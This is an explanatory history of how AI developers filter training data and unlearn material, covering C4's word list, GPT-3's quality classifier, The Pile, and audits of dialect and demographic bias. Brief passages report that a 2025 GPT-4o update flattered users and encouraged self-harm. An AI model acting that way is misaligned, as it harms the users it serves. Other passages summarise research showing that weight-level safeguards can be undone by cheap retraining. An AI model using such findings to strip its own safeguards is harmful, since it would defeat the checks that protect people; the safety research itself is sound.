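# From Toxicity Filtering to Hazardous-Knowledge Removal: A History of Data-Centric AI Safety

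## What data-centric safety means and how it is tested

Data-centric AI safety is the attempt to make AI systems safer by changing the data they learn from or removing what they have already learned. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) calls its method a "data-centric pretraining framework", but the practice goes back at least to the word lists engineers used to clean the first web-scale text collections. Other safety methods, such as checking a system's answers before a user sees them, leave the data unchanged.

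### From web page to released model

A language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Developers train the model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, by having it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each poor prediction, the training process adjusts the weights slightly. The model picks up facts and ways of behaving through these adjustments, without developers entering them by hand. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a government summit in 2023, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to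 develop.

Suppose one page in the pretraining corpus comes from a patients' forum. A woman writes that a man in the waiting room called her a slur, which she spells out, and then correctly warns that grapefruit juice can raise blood levels of some cholesterol drugs. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to predict both the slur and the warning, without distinguishing between them.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as answers that people wrote or rated. They then either offer the model as a service, through a website or a programming interface, and keep its weights private, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases of 2025. When an April update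 of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Anyone with a copy can also turn off any filters around the model, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights, and retraining can erode those too.

### Four places to intervene

Developers first choose what data to collect. They can leave out the patients' forum, or block sites known for pornography and abuse, a practice that Casper and colleagues describe as common but not standardised. This takes little effort but is imprecise, since excluding the forum removes its drug advice along with its insults. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, anyone who filters a public dataset also indirectly shapes the models that others train on it.

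Filtering comes next, after the page has been collected but before training begins. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses whose presence causes a program to drop or flag a document. Because the slur is on the list, the program drops the whole page. Most pretraining still relies on simple filters like this, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). A classifier, a small model that scores documents, can base its score on more of the page. Quality classifiers score documents by how closely they resemble text the builders chose as good, so the woman's post might fail for its spelling alone. Other classifiers score toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language, though in practice "toxic" usually means whatever an automatic scorer rates as toxic. Such a scorer may well miss that she is quoting someone else. A filter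 can also act on parts of a page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, kept documents in the corpus and blocked learning only from the unwanted tokens. On the forum page, this would block learning from the slur but still let the model learn from the text about grapefruit.

If the model has already learned from the page, the developer can steer it. Fine-tuning on suitable examples teaches it to avoid the slur or decline certain requests. Methods meant to make a trained language model produce less toxic text are called detoxification. Steering is limited because it mostly changes the model's output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, safety fine-tuning often amounts to a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place.

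The last option is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The developer supplies a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep, then trains the model to perform worse on the first while maintaining its performance on the second. *DETER* (2026) contrasts filtering, which removes the training signal, with unlearning, which alters a finished model through its outputs or internal representations. Because unlearning is defined by behavior, a model that answers drug questions no better than chance may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have lost the usual way of retrieving it.

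Some recent methods fall between filtering and removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that gathers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights during training, so the developer can delete that part afterwards. It was developed because good labels for billions of words are hard to get, and it tolerates labeling mistakes.

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Rathi and Radford wanted to study it, but the models within their budget were too weak to show any dangerous ability, so they filtered out medical knowledge instead. Most public research relies on substitutes. In weapons-related work, the usual substitute is proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive material closely related to the hazardous kind.

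Filtering training data does not stop a user from pasting hazardous text into a question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered data made good use of text supplied this way. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted material, kept models from answering even when the prompt contained the answer, but it failed when the researchers combined supplied text with retraining.

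### Precision and recall

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some documents that are not targets and misses some that are. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are true targets, and recall is the share of true targets that the filter flags. For example, a classifier might score 10,000 pages, of which 100 contain the target, and the developer chooses the score above which the filter removes a page.

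| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pages flagged | 150 | 400 |
| True targets among them | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 90/150 = 60% | 98/400 = 24.5% |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 98/100 = 98% |
| Harmless pages lost | 60 | 302 |
| Target pages left in | 10 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold removes eight more targets but also 242 more harmless pages. Modern corpora hold at least hundreds of millions of documents. In a corpus of 100 million with the same proportions, the low threshold would discard about three million harmless pages and still leave 20,000 targets in the training data.

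Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed document could do. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the best F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, which here is 0.72 for the high threshold and 0.39 for the low one. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they were concerned about weapons. Precision and recall also depend on who or what labels the true targets. Flagging the woman's page for toxicity is an error if the labels come from readers who notice that she is reporting abuse, but it may count as a success and raise the filter's precision if they come from an automatic scorer.

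### How a model talks and what it knows

A tendency, which many researchers call a propensity, is how a model is inclined to behave, such as whether it swears or goes along with a harmful request. A capability is what the model can do, which in this history mostly means what it knows. The builders of the early filters focused on tendencies because they did not want models that produced slurs or pornography. From 2022 onward, as concern about weapons grew, researchers used the same tools to limit capabilities.

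Whether filtering works seems to depend on what is filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that language models trained without certain biology texts were hard to retrain in that subject. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, which filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found no consistent advantage over unfiltered models under retraining. They speculate that the results differ because a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and are learned from a small subset of documents.

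The forum page makes the idea plausible but also shows its limits. Removing the page does almost nothing about the slur, which appears all over the web and which a user can always supply, or about the grapefruit warning, which also appears in leaflets and textbooks. A filter can keep a model ignorant of something only if few documents contain it or the filter catches nearly all of them.

Casper and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the *Deep Ignorance* team, draw a similar distinction, finding that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for toxicity or refusal. They also note two cases of knowledge filtering that don't fit this pattern well, niche scientific topics and a filter for gpt-oss that other researchers found ineffective. The distinction is a good first guide to the results, but it is fairly new and rests on a small number of models.

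It also bears on an older worry that a model must have seen bad material to decline it properly. Work on toxicity gives that worry some support, but Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

### Kinds of evidence

Builders' own records are the papers and code in which the makers of a corpus describe it. They can show which rules the makers applied, such as a blocklist that included a particular slur, but someone has to look at the data to learn what the rules did. A dataset audit examines what a dataset contains or leaves out, and is often done by people who did not build it. It can show how many patients' forums were removed, but not how their absence affected a model.

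Tests on representations examine the numbers inside a trained system. The oldest of these tests are for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Such tests can show whether an unwanted association, such as one between "nurse" and "woman", is still measurable after a correction, but not whether users of the finished product would notice it.

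Researchers can show cause and effect by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing them. Stella Biderman, of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is expensive and slow. The public experiments are therefore small. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and Rathi and Radford's largest has 1.8 billion, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Many of these experiments also measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which can sometimes be answered correctly without that knowledge. On one widely used four-option test of proxy knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% by picking the longest answer.

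To measure tamper resistance, researchers try to restore the knowledge a safeguard removed and record how much further training this takes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, count a filtered model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered one. A quick recovery shows that the safeguard is easy to undo, but a failed attempt shows only that this attack, with this much training, was not enough. Recovery is ambiguous when a model is retrained on the missing material, because it may be learning that material afresh. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on unrelated encyclopedia text, to see whether the safeguards survive the ordinary adaptation that legitimate users carry out. This test avoids the ambiguity, because any knowledge that returns must still have been in the model.

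Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task (or a safe stand-in for one) with an AI system than without it. These trials come closest to measuring real-world harm, but they are slow, and the models they test may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Developers' disclosures seldom show much more than that a company claims to have filtered its data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists material that the model's developer removed or redacted, including duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but its short passage on filtering gives no amounts or error rates. O'Brien and colleagues had also found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

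### Timeline

- **2016:** Bolukbasi and colleagues publish a method for reducing gender stereotypes in word embeddings.
- **2019:** Google researchers build C4, a web text corpus, and drop every page that contains a word on a blocklist.
- **2020:** Gehman and colleagues show that language models can produce toxic text even from harmless openings.
- **2021:** Dodge and colleagues audit C4 and report what its blocklist removed.
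- **2022:** Researchers at a drug-discovery company warn that a model for designing medicines can also propose toxic agents.
- **November 2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
- **December 2023:** The makers of LAION-5B, an image dataset, withdraw it after an audit finds links to child sexual abuse material.
- **March 2024:** Li and colleagues release WMDP, a public test of weapons-related proxy knowledge, together with an unlearning method.
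- **August 2025:** O'Brien and colleagues publish *Deep Ignorance*; a week later Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report Anthropic's experiment with filtering weapons-related text.
- **February 2026:** Researchers report a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology.
- **October 2026:** Maiwald and colleagues find that filtering viral data weakens protein models on viruses, and that about $80 of computing undoes it.

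## How the first web-scale text corpora were filtered

Most of the text in the early pretraining corpora came from Common Crawl, a public archive that downloads web pages and strips out their markup. It produces around 20 terabytes of text a month. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes most of this text as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicated text. Anyone training a model on Common Crawl therefore had to filter it for quality. Some builders also filtered out offensive content, such as pornography and slurs. The two kinds of filtering are easy to confuse because a single program often did both, but they used different rules and had different side effects.

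### WebText and the votes of Reddit users

OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to filter WebText, the corpus it built for its 2019 language model, GPT-2. Users of Reddit vote links up or down, and WebText included only pages linked there with a score of at least 3. According to Raffel and colleagues, the idea was that users would only upvote good text. The corpus came to 40 gigabytes.

WebText's Reddit filter is purely a quality filter, so an abusive page passes if the link to it is popular. It also leaves out most of the web, because most pages never appear on Reddit. When Raffel and colleagues tried to imitate WebText by keeping only pages in their own corpus that were on a public list of Reddit links, they got about 2 gigabytes from one month of Common Crawl and 17 gigabytes from twelve months. The patients' forum page from the previous section would have got into WebText only if somebody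 had posted it on Reddit and a few others had liked it.

### C4's rules for quality

Raffel and colleagues at Google wanted a much larger corpus that they could share. They filtered the April 2019 crawl with hand-written rules, which left about 750 gigabytes of English text. They named it the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and trained a model called T5 on it.

Most of the rules test whether text is ordinary prose. The program kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages that a language detector did not rate as English with at least 99% probability. When a three-sentence passage appeared more than once, it kept one copy. It deleted every line with the word "Javascript", because many pages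 carry a warning to switch Javascript on. It also dropped every page with a curly bracket, because many programming languages use them and ordinary prose does not.

The bracket rule also discards programming tutorials along with stray code, and the Javascript rule cuts lines from articles about Javascript. Raffel and colleagues accepted this because they had particular tests in mind, such as translation, summarisation and answering questions. They wanted to remove text "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", and their examples were offensive language, placeholder text and source code. Even the rule against offensive language was therefore first published as a way to remove unhelpful text, rather than as a safety measure.

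Dodge, Sap and colleagues later rebuilt C4 with different filters switched on, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports how much text each group of rules removed.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

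The quality rules removed about 64% of the English documents and 86% of the tokens before the word list removed anything.

### C4's word list

The simplest rule, and the only one aimed at offensive content, removed any page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

According to *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023), engineers at Shutterstock, a stock photo company, wrote the word list that Google used to filter C4. They made it to clean up autocomplete suggestions in a search box. It has over 400 words and exists in 28 languages, including Klingon. A crude list is good enough for autocomplete, because a customer who loses a harmless suggestion can still type the word out. In C4, wrongly blocking a harmless word removes a page of training text.

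In July 2022, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about why the team had filtered the corpus with a photo agency's autocomplete list. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They were reluctant to decide for themselves what counted as acceptable web content, and Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Google's lawyers had also ruled out using the company's private crawl of the web, which left the team with Common Crawl and its known share of pornography and hate speech. A public list written by someone else got around these problems, and the creator called it "the best bad option". This is one person's account, given three years later, but it explains why a well-resourced company used such a list, which the published paper does not. The creator also told Orr that the team had half expected the list to remove text by and about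 marginalised people, and later audits confirmed that it did.

The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept.

A rule that reacts to any single word will do this. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is on the list, and that listed words fall at random. Each word then has a probability of 1 − 1/10,000 of being harmless, and a page of n words survives only if all n of them are. The chance of dropping the page is

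1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If blocklisted words occur at the same rate in every text, the program has a 4% chance of discarding a 400-word page, 13% for 1,400 words and 63% for 10,000 words, and it is almost certain to discard a 100,000-word book. It may discard a 10,000-word court judgment or history of slang because of one word that makes up a hundredth of a percent of the text.

Listed words cluster on pornographic sites rather than appearing at random, and some kinds of writing that use them, such as erotic fiction, may tend to be long. The counts from Dodge and colleagues can't separate this effect from the higher chance that any longer page contains a listed word. Both probably contributed.

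### GPT-3's classifier and its random draw

For GPT-3, OpenAI started from far more web text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2016 to 2019 and reduced them from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They trained a quality classifier rather than writing rules for good prose, with WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of a document's word features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

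Training examples were labelled by source, and nobody judged the quality of individual pages. Even a well-written page from the crawl counted as a negative example, so the score measures how much a document resembles the reference collections. Through WebText, Reddit users' preferences also influenced which pages were chosen for GPT-3, including pages that no Reddit user had seen.

Brown and colleagues selected documents partly at random rather than keeping every one above a fixed score. For each document, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 minus the document's score. They set the distribution's parameter, α, to 9.

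The odds follow from the formula in their appendix, which calls a function from NumPy, a standard programming library. NumPy's version of the distribution starts at 0, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. Putting 1 − s in place of x, for a document with score s, gives a chance of keeping it of

(2 − s)^−9

(The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1. Since 1 − s is never more than 1, that version would have kept everything.)

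| Score | Calculation | Chance of keeping the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2⁹ | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1/1.5⁹ | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 1/1.1⁹ | 42% |
| 1 | 1/1⁹ | 100% |

Under this rule, a page with a completely ambiguous score has about a 1 in 38 chance of being kept, and even a page that scores 0.9 is more likely to be removed than kept. No score rules a page out altogether, because the team wanted mostly high-scoring documents together with some that were unlike the reference text. They chose 9 because it matched the scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

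OpenAI then favoured quality a second time when it chose how much of each source to train on. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion available tokens, about 82%, but only 60% of the tokens used to train GPT-3. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

None of the steps that Brown and colleagues describe screens for offensive text. The classifier would give a page full of slurs a lower score only to the extent that slurs are rarer in Wikipedia, books and WebText than in the crawl.

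OpenAI did not release the classifier or the data, so researchers had to rebuild the filter to study it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a replica trained on 240 million tokens each of reference text and crawled text, which it told apart with about 92% accuracy. This high accuracy shows that the replica could separate the two sources, but not that the rejected pages were bad.

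### Why The Pile and Gopher did it differently

EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, built *The Pile* (Gao et al., 2021), an open corpus for training models like GPT-3. It contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and a filtered portion of Common Crawl. EleutherAI was much less willing than Google to remove offensive text.

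The Pile paper preferred "to *document* rather than *eliminate*" troubling material so that the people who trained models could choose, partly because the right training data depends on the use, which the builders of a general corpus can't know. It published the rates of profanity that an automatic checker found in each of the 22 sources. It also warned that the checker flagged the German word "die", which means "the", so the check covered only English sentences. By this measure, the Pile as a whole was less profane than its Common Crawl portion.

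Their other reason was that a capable model should be able to understand racist text and decide to ignore it, just as a person can read something racist without at once becoming racist. They called attacking the problem through the training set "unproductive". They admitted that the technology for such a model did not yet exist, and that for the time being they had made editorial decisions and left out several datasets. Their argument was therefore more about the direction of research than about the corpus in hand. A similar worry arose later, that a model must have seen bad material to decline it well.

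Gao and colleagues filtered the Pile's Common Crawl portion for quality with the same kind of classifier and random draw as OpenAI, but they set α to 3. A page with a score of 0 then has a 12.5% chance of staying in, about sixty times its chance under GPT-3's setting.

Gao and colleagues had some evidence for filtering lightly. They trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 gigabytes of text each. One used The Pile, one used nearly raw Common Crawl, and one used the English part of CC-100, a corpus whose builders had discarded pages that looked too different from Wikipedia or too similar to it. The CC-100 model clearly beat the raw model on two standard tests, one of which consists of Wikipedia articles. The order reversed on held-out text from The Pile, where models are scored by the bits they need to encode each byte, and lower is better. The raw model scored 1.13 and the CC-100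 model 1.33, and on computer code they scored 0.93 and 1.65. Gao and colleagues suspected that the Wikipedia filter had reduced the variety of the text too much, and advised others to be careful. The comparison supports this suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the two corpora differed in more than one filter. It does show that a filtered corpus can look better or worse depending on the test.

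Gao and colleagues added a large archive of biomedical papers to The Pile and gave it 14% of the training mix, hoping it would help medical applications. In 2021 they saw specialist science as something models lacked, whereas filters later in the 2020s removed some of it.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on its own collection, MassiveText. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) acknowledges that the training set contains harmful content. It measures toxicity and bias in the trained model and discusses which undesirable behaviour to address before training and which after. DeepMind filtered MassiveText for quality with hand-written rules, and *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, cites Rae and colleagues for arguments against using a model to judge quality. Anyone can read such rules, so a builder can say exactly why C4 dropped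 a page containing a curly bracket. A classifier's decision is harder to explain because it depends on the weights of a great many words.

### Whether the filters improved the models

The papers introducing these corpora give little evidence of how the filters affected the models. Raffel and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They trained a model of about 220 million parameters on C4, and the same model on a version filtered only by the language detector. The model trained on the less filtered version did worse on every task, scoring 68.0 against 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and 81.5 against 83.3 on GLUE, its easier predecessor. But they switched off all the other rules together, so the gain could have come from removing duplicates and menus, even if the word list had no effect or did harm. Their tests covered understanding, summarising, question answering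 and translation, so they could not have shown whether the word list made the model less likely to write a slur. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues report that their re-weighting improved the model's predictions on a range of other texts, but they give no figures.

In the C4 paper, a model trained on a 17-gigabyte imitation of WebText matched or outperformed one trained on C4 on most tasks, although C4 was about forty times larger. This complicates the case for large corpora built with rules, because human votes had picked out useful text more efficiently. But the WebText imitation was so small that a longer training run would have had to repeat it many times.

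*Dolma* later tested filters on models of 1.2 billion parameters and found that C4's punctuation rule alone worked better than either the full set of C4 rules or the full set of Gopher rules. It also sorted documents by their resemblance to Wikipedia and reported, as a surprise, that the hand-written rules left the shares of high, medium and low resemblance unchanged. Rules and classifiers evidently measure different kinds of "quality", so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

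The missing experiment on the word list at least became possible in 2021, when Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without that filter.

### The same tools in later corpora

Later corpora adopted both of the early tools. mC4, a multilingual successor to C4, again used a bad-word filter. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez et al., 2022) describes a milder method for OSCAR, another multilingual corpus. It labeled pages using a blocklist of about 3.7 million adult web addresses and domains, of a kind that schools use to control internet access. The labeled pages stayed in the corpus, and users could decide whether to drop them. Matching addresses also avoids the length problem, since a long page on a respectable site is no more likely to match than a short one, but it misses any site that isn't on the list.

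Classifiers became a more common way to filter for quality. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several ways of using a model to choose training text, and fastText, a small, fast word-based classifier, did better than more elaborate methods and best overall. The comparison included a reference mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, meant to approximate the one used for GPT-3. People still disagree about what such classifiers select for, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines their pitfalls.

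Most pretraining in 2026 still relies on simple filters such as blocklists. Builders' views of what is worth keeping have changed more than their tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 23.8 trillion tokens of "diverse, curated, high-quality" text and special methods for preserving code, mathematics and science, whereas C4's builders had dropped any page with a curly bracket. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues used the old tools for a new purpose, combining a word list with a classifier to remove a dangerous part of biology from a model's training data.

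## Audits of what text filters kept and removed

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without its word-list filter and examined the 30 million documents the filter had removed.

### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues clustered a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 groups by their distinctive words. Only 16 of the groups were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The patients' forum page from the first section would probably have been in a medical group. The list evidently removed a great deal besides pornography, though the remaining 69% is not exactly its error rate, because a medical group can still contain some obscene pages and a political one can contain hate speech.

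The team then searched for 22 patterns of words about gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The audit scored each term by how often the list removed pages containing it. A score of zero means the list removed those pages at the average rate, and a positive score means it removed them more often. Pages with terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", were the most likely to be removed, ahead of pages with racial and ethnic terms. The team also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

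By the same count, most of the removed pages containing either word were pages the list was meant to catch. The sample is also small. Even if the team read 50 pages for each word, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 13% to 35% for the share of "lesbian" pages removed by mistake, and 24% to 50% for "gay" pages.

### Guessing dialect from tweets

The audit's widest gap was between dialects. The word list removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in an "other" category.

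Dodge and colleagues did not know who had written the pages, and they considered guessing both infeasible and ethically questionable. They estimated dialect instead, using a model that earlier researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census figures for race and ethnicity. Words that are common in tweets from areas with many Black residents count towards African American English, and the other categories work the same way. The model gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the document to the most probable one.

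This method can mislabel documents. Census figures for an area do not identify the author of a tweet, and most web pages do not read like tweets. With four categories, a document can also receive a label whose probability is well below one half.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked the labels by having three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the same model had flagged. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more, so the labels were less reliable at higher probabilities. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne's.

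The 42% is therefore best read as a removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods. Some of those pages are song lyrics or keyword spam, which may be especially likely to contain a listed word. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 such documents in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, which gives a somewhat lower rate of 37%.

A second program also supports the direction of the finding. Deas and colleagues used it to look for 17 grammatical constructions of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "he running", and all of them were rarer after filtering with the word list. However, the list accounts for only a small part of the dialect's scarcity in C4, since even without it only 0.11% of documents received the label.

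### Unwanted text that passed the filters

Filters also let through text that their builders had tried to exclude. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about what language models write, also measured toxicity in WebText, the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each corpus has about 8 million documents. The paper counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on Perspective API, a widely used automatic toxicity scorer. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000) were toxic. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had left out links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities.

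Gehman and colleagues traced at least 63,000 WebText documents to links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted to users who ask for access). The true number is probably higher, because WebText came without web addresses and they could trace only the documents that also appeared in OpenWebText. Documents shared in these communities scored as much more toxic than others, but not every page linked there was hateful, since members also post ordinary news articles. The toxicity scorer relies heavily on individual words, so it can miss subtle abuse and flag harmless text.

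*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) examined Common Crawl, the raw material of C4 and GPT-3. It sampled 1% of the files from a crawl of late 2020, which left about 5.8 million pages after sorting by language. Three ways of detecting hate speech flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of the pages, but they often flagged different pages. A list of hateful phrases found racial slurs, one classifier also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and another flagged many pornographic pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups. The phrase list flagged 17.78% of pages if one phrase was enough, 6.38% if it took three, and 1.16% if it took ten.

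Luccioni and Viviano then tested whether a quality filter would have removed this material. They measured each page's perplexity, which is how badly a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page, and divided the pages into thirds from best to worst predicted. The filter worked well on pornography, since pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best third and 1.98% of the worst. But one hate-speech classifier flagged 5.77% of the best third and 5.66% of the worst, so by that measure the filter would have made almost no difference. The other classifier found less hate speech in the best third, 3.47% against 5.09%. A perplexity filter can miss hate speech that is written as fluently as an encyclopedia article.

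### Which school newspapers a quality classifier favoured

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues examined whose writing GPT-3's quality classifier favoured by running their replica of it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar subjects everywhere and each can be matched to census data for its area.

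Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest in a regression on 968 schools that held the other factors fixed. A doubling of local home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, was associated with an increase of one point out of 100 in a newspaper's average score.

The effects add up, however. A hypothetical school in a fully urban county might differ from one in a fully rural county by having 60% graduates in its area instead of 20%, homes worth four times as much, and four times as many pupils. The regression predicts a gap of about 12.5 points between the two schools (6.9 + 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.2). Under GPT-3's random draw, an article scoring 0.30 has a 0.8% chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.425 has a 1.7% chance, about double. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's own scores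 are not public. The demographic factors together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

Subject matter made a larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The classifier's scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from factual news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of reference text favours some people's way of writing. Their results support this more strongly for style and subject than for social background.

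### Repeating the test on newer filters

Two studies from 2025 ran similar tests on later filters. One, by Deas and colleagues, tried 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given the criticism of Wikipedia as a standard. Deas and colleagues selected texts to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 0.8, but when they checked C4 by hand, fewer than a third of the texts in that range had any features of African American English. The result may therefore reflect how the filters treat lyrics and lists of musicians more than how they treat people's everyday writing.

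Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of real people rather than examining dialect. They took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, and applied seven filters. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

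| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
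| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removed women almost twice as often as men, partly because it removed pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers filtered out. The gap was negligible for Perspective API. The method covers only people notable enough to be in the database, which has more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

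The two quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often and did poorly at removing harmful text. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Both filters slightly raised the share of flagged sentences in the corpus. This agrees with Luccioni and Viviano's result for hate speech and means that corpus builders cannot rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text.

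### The case for documenting datasets

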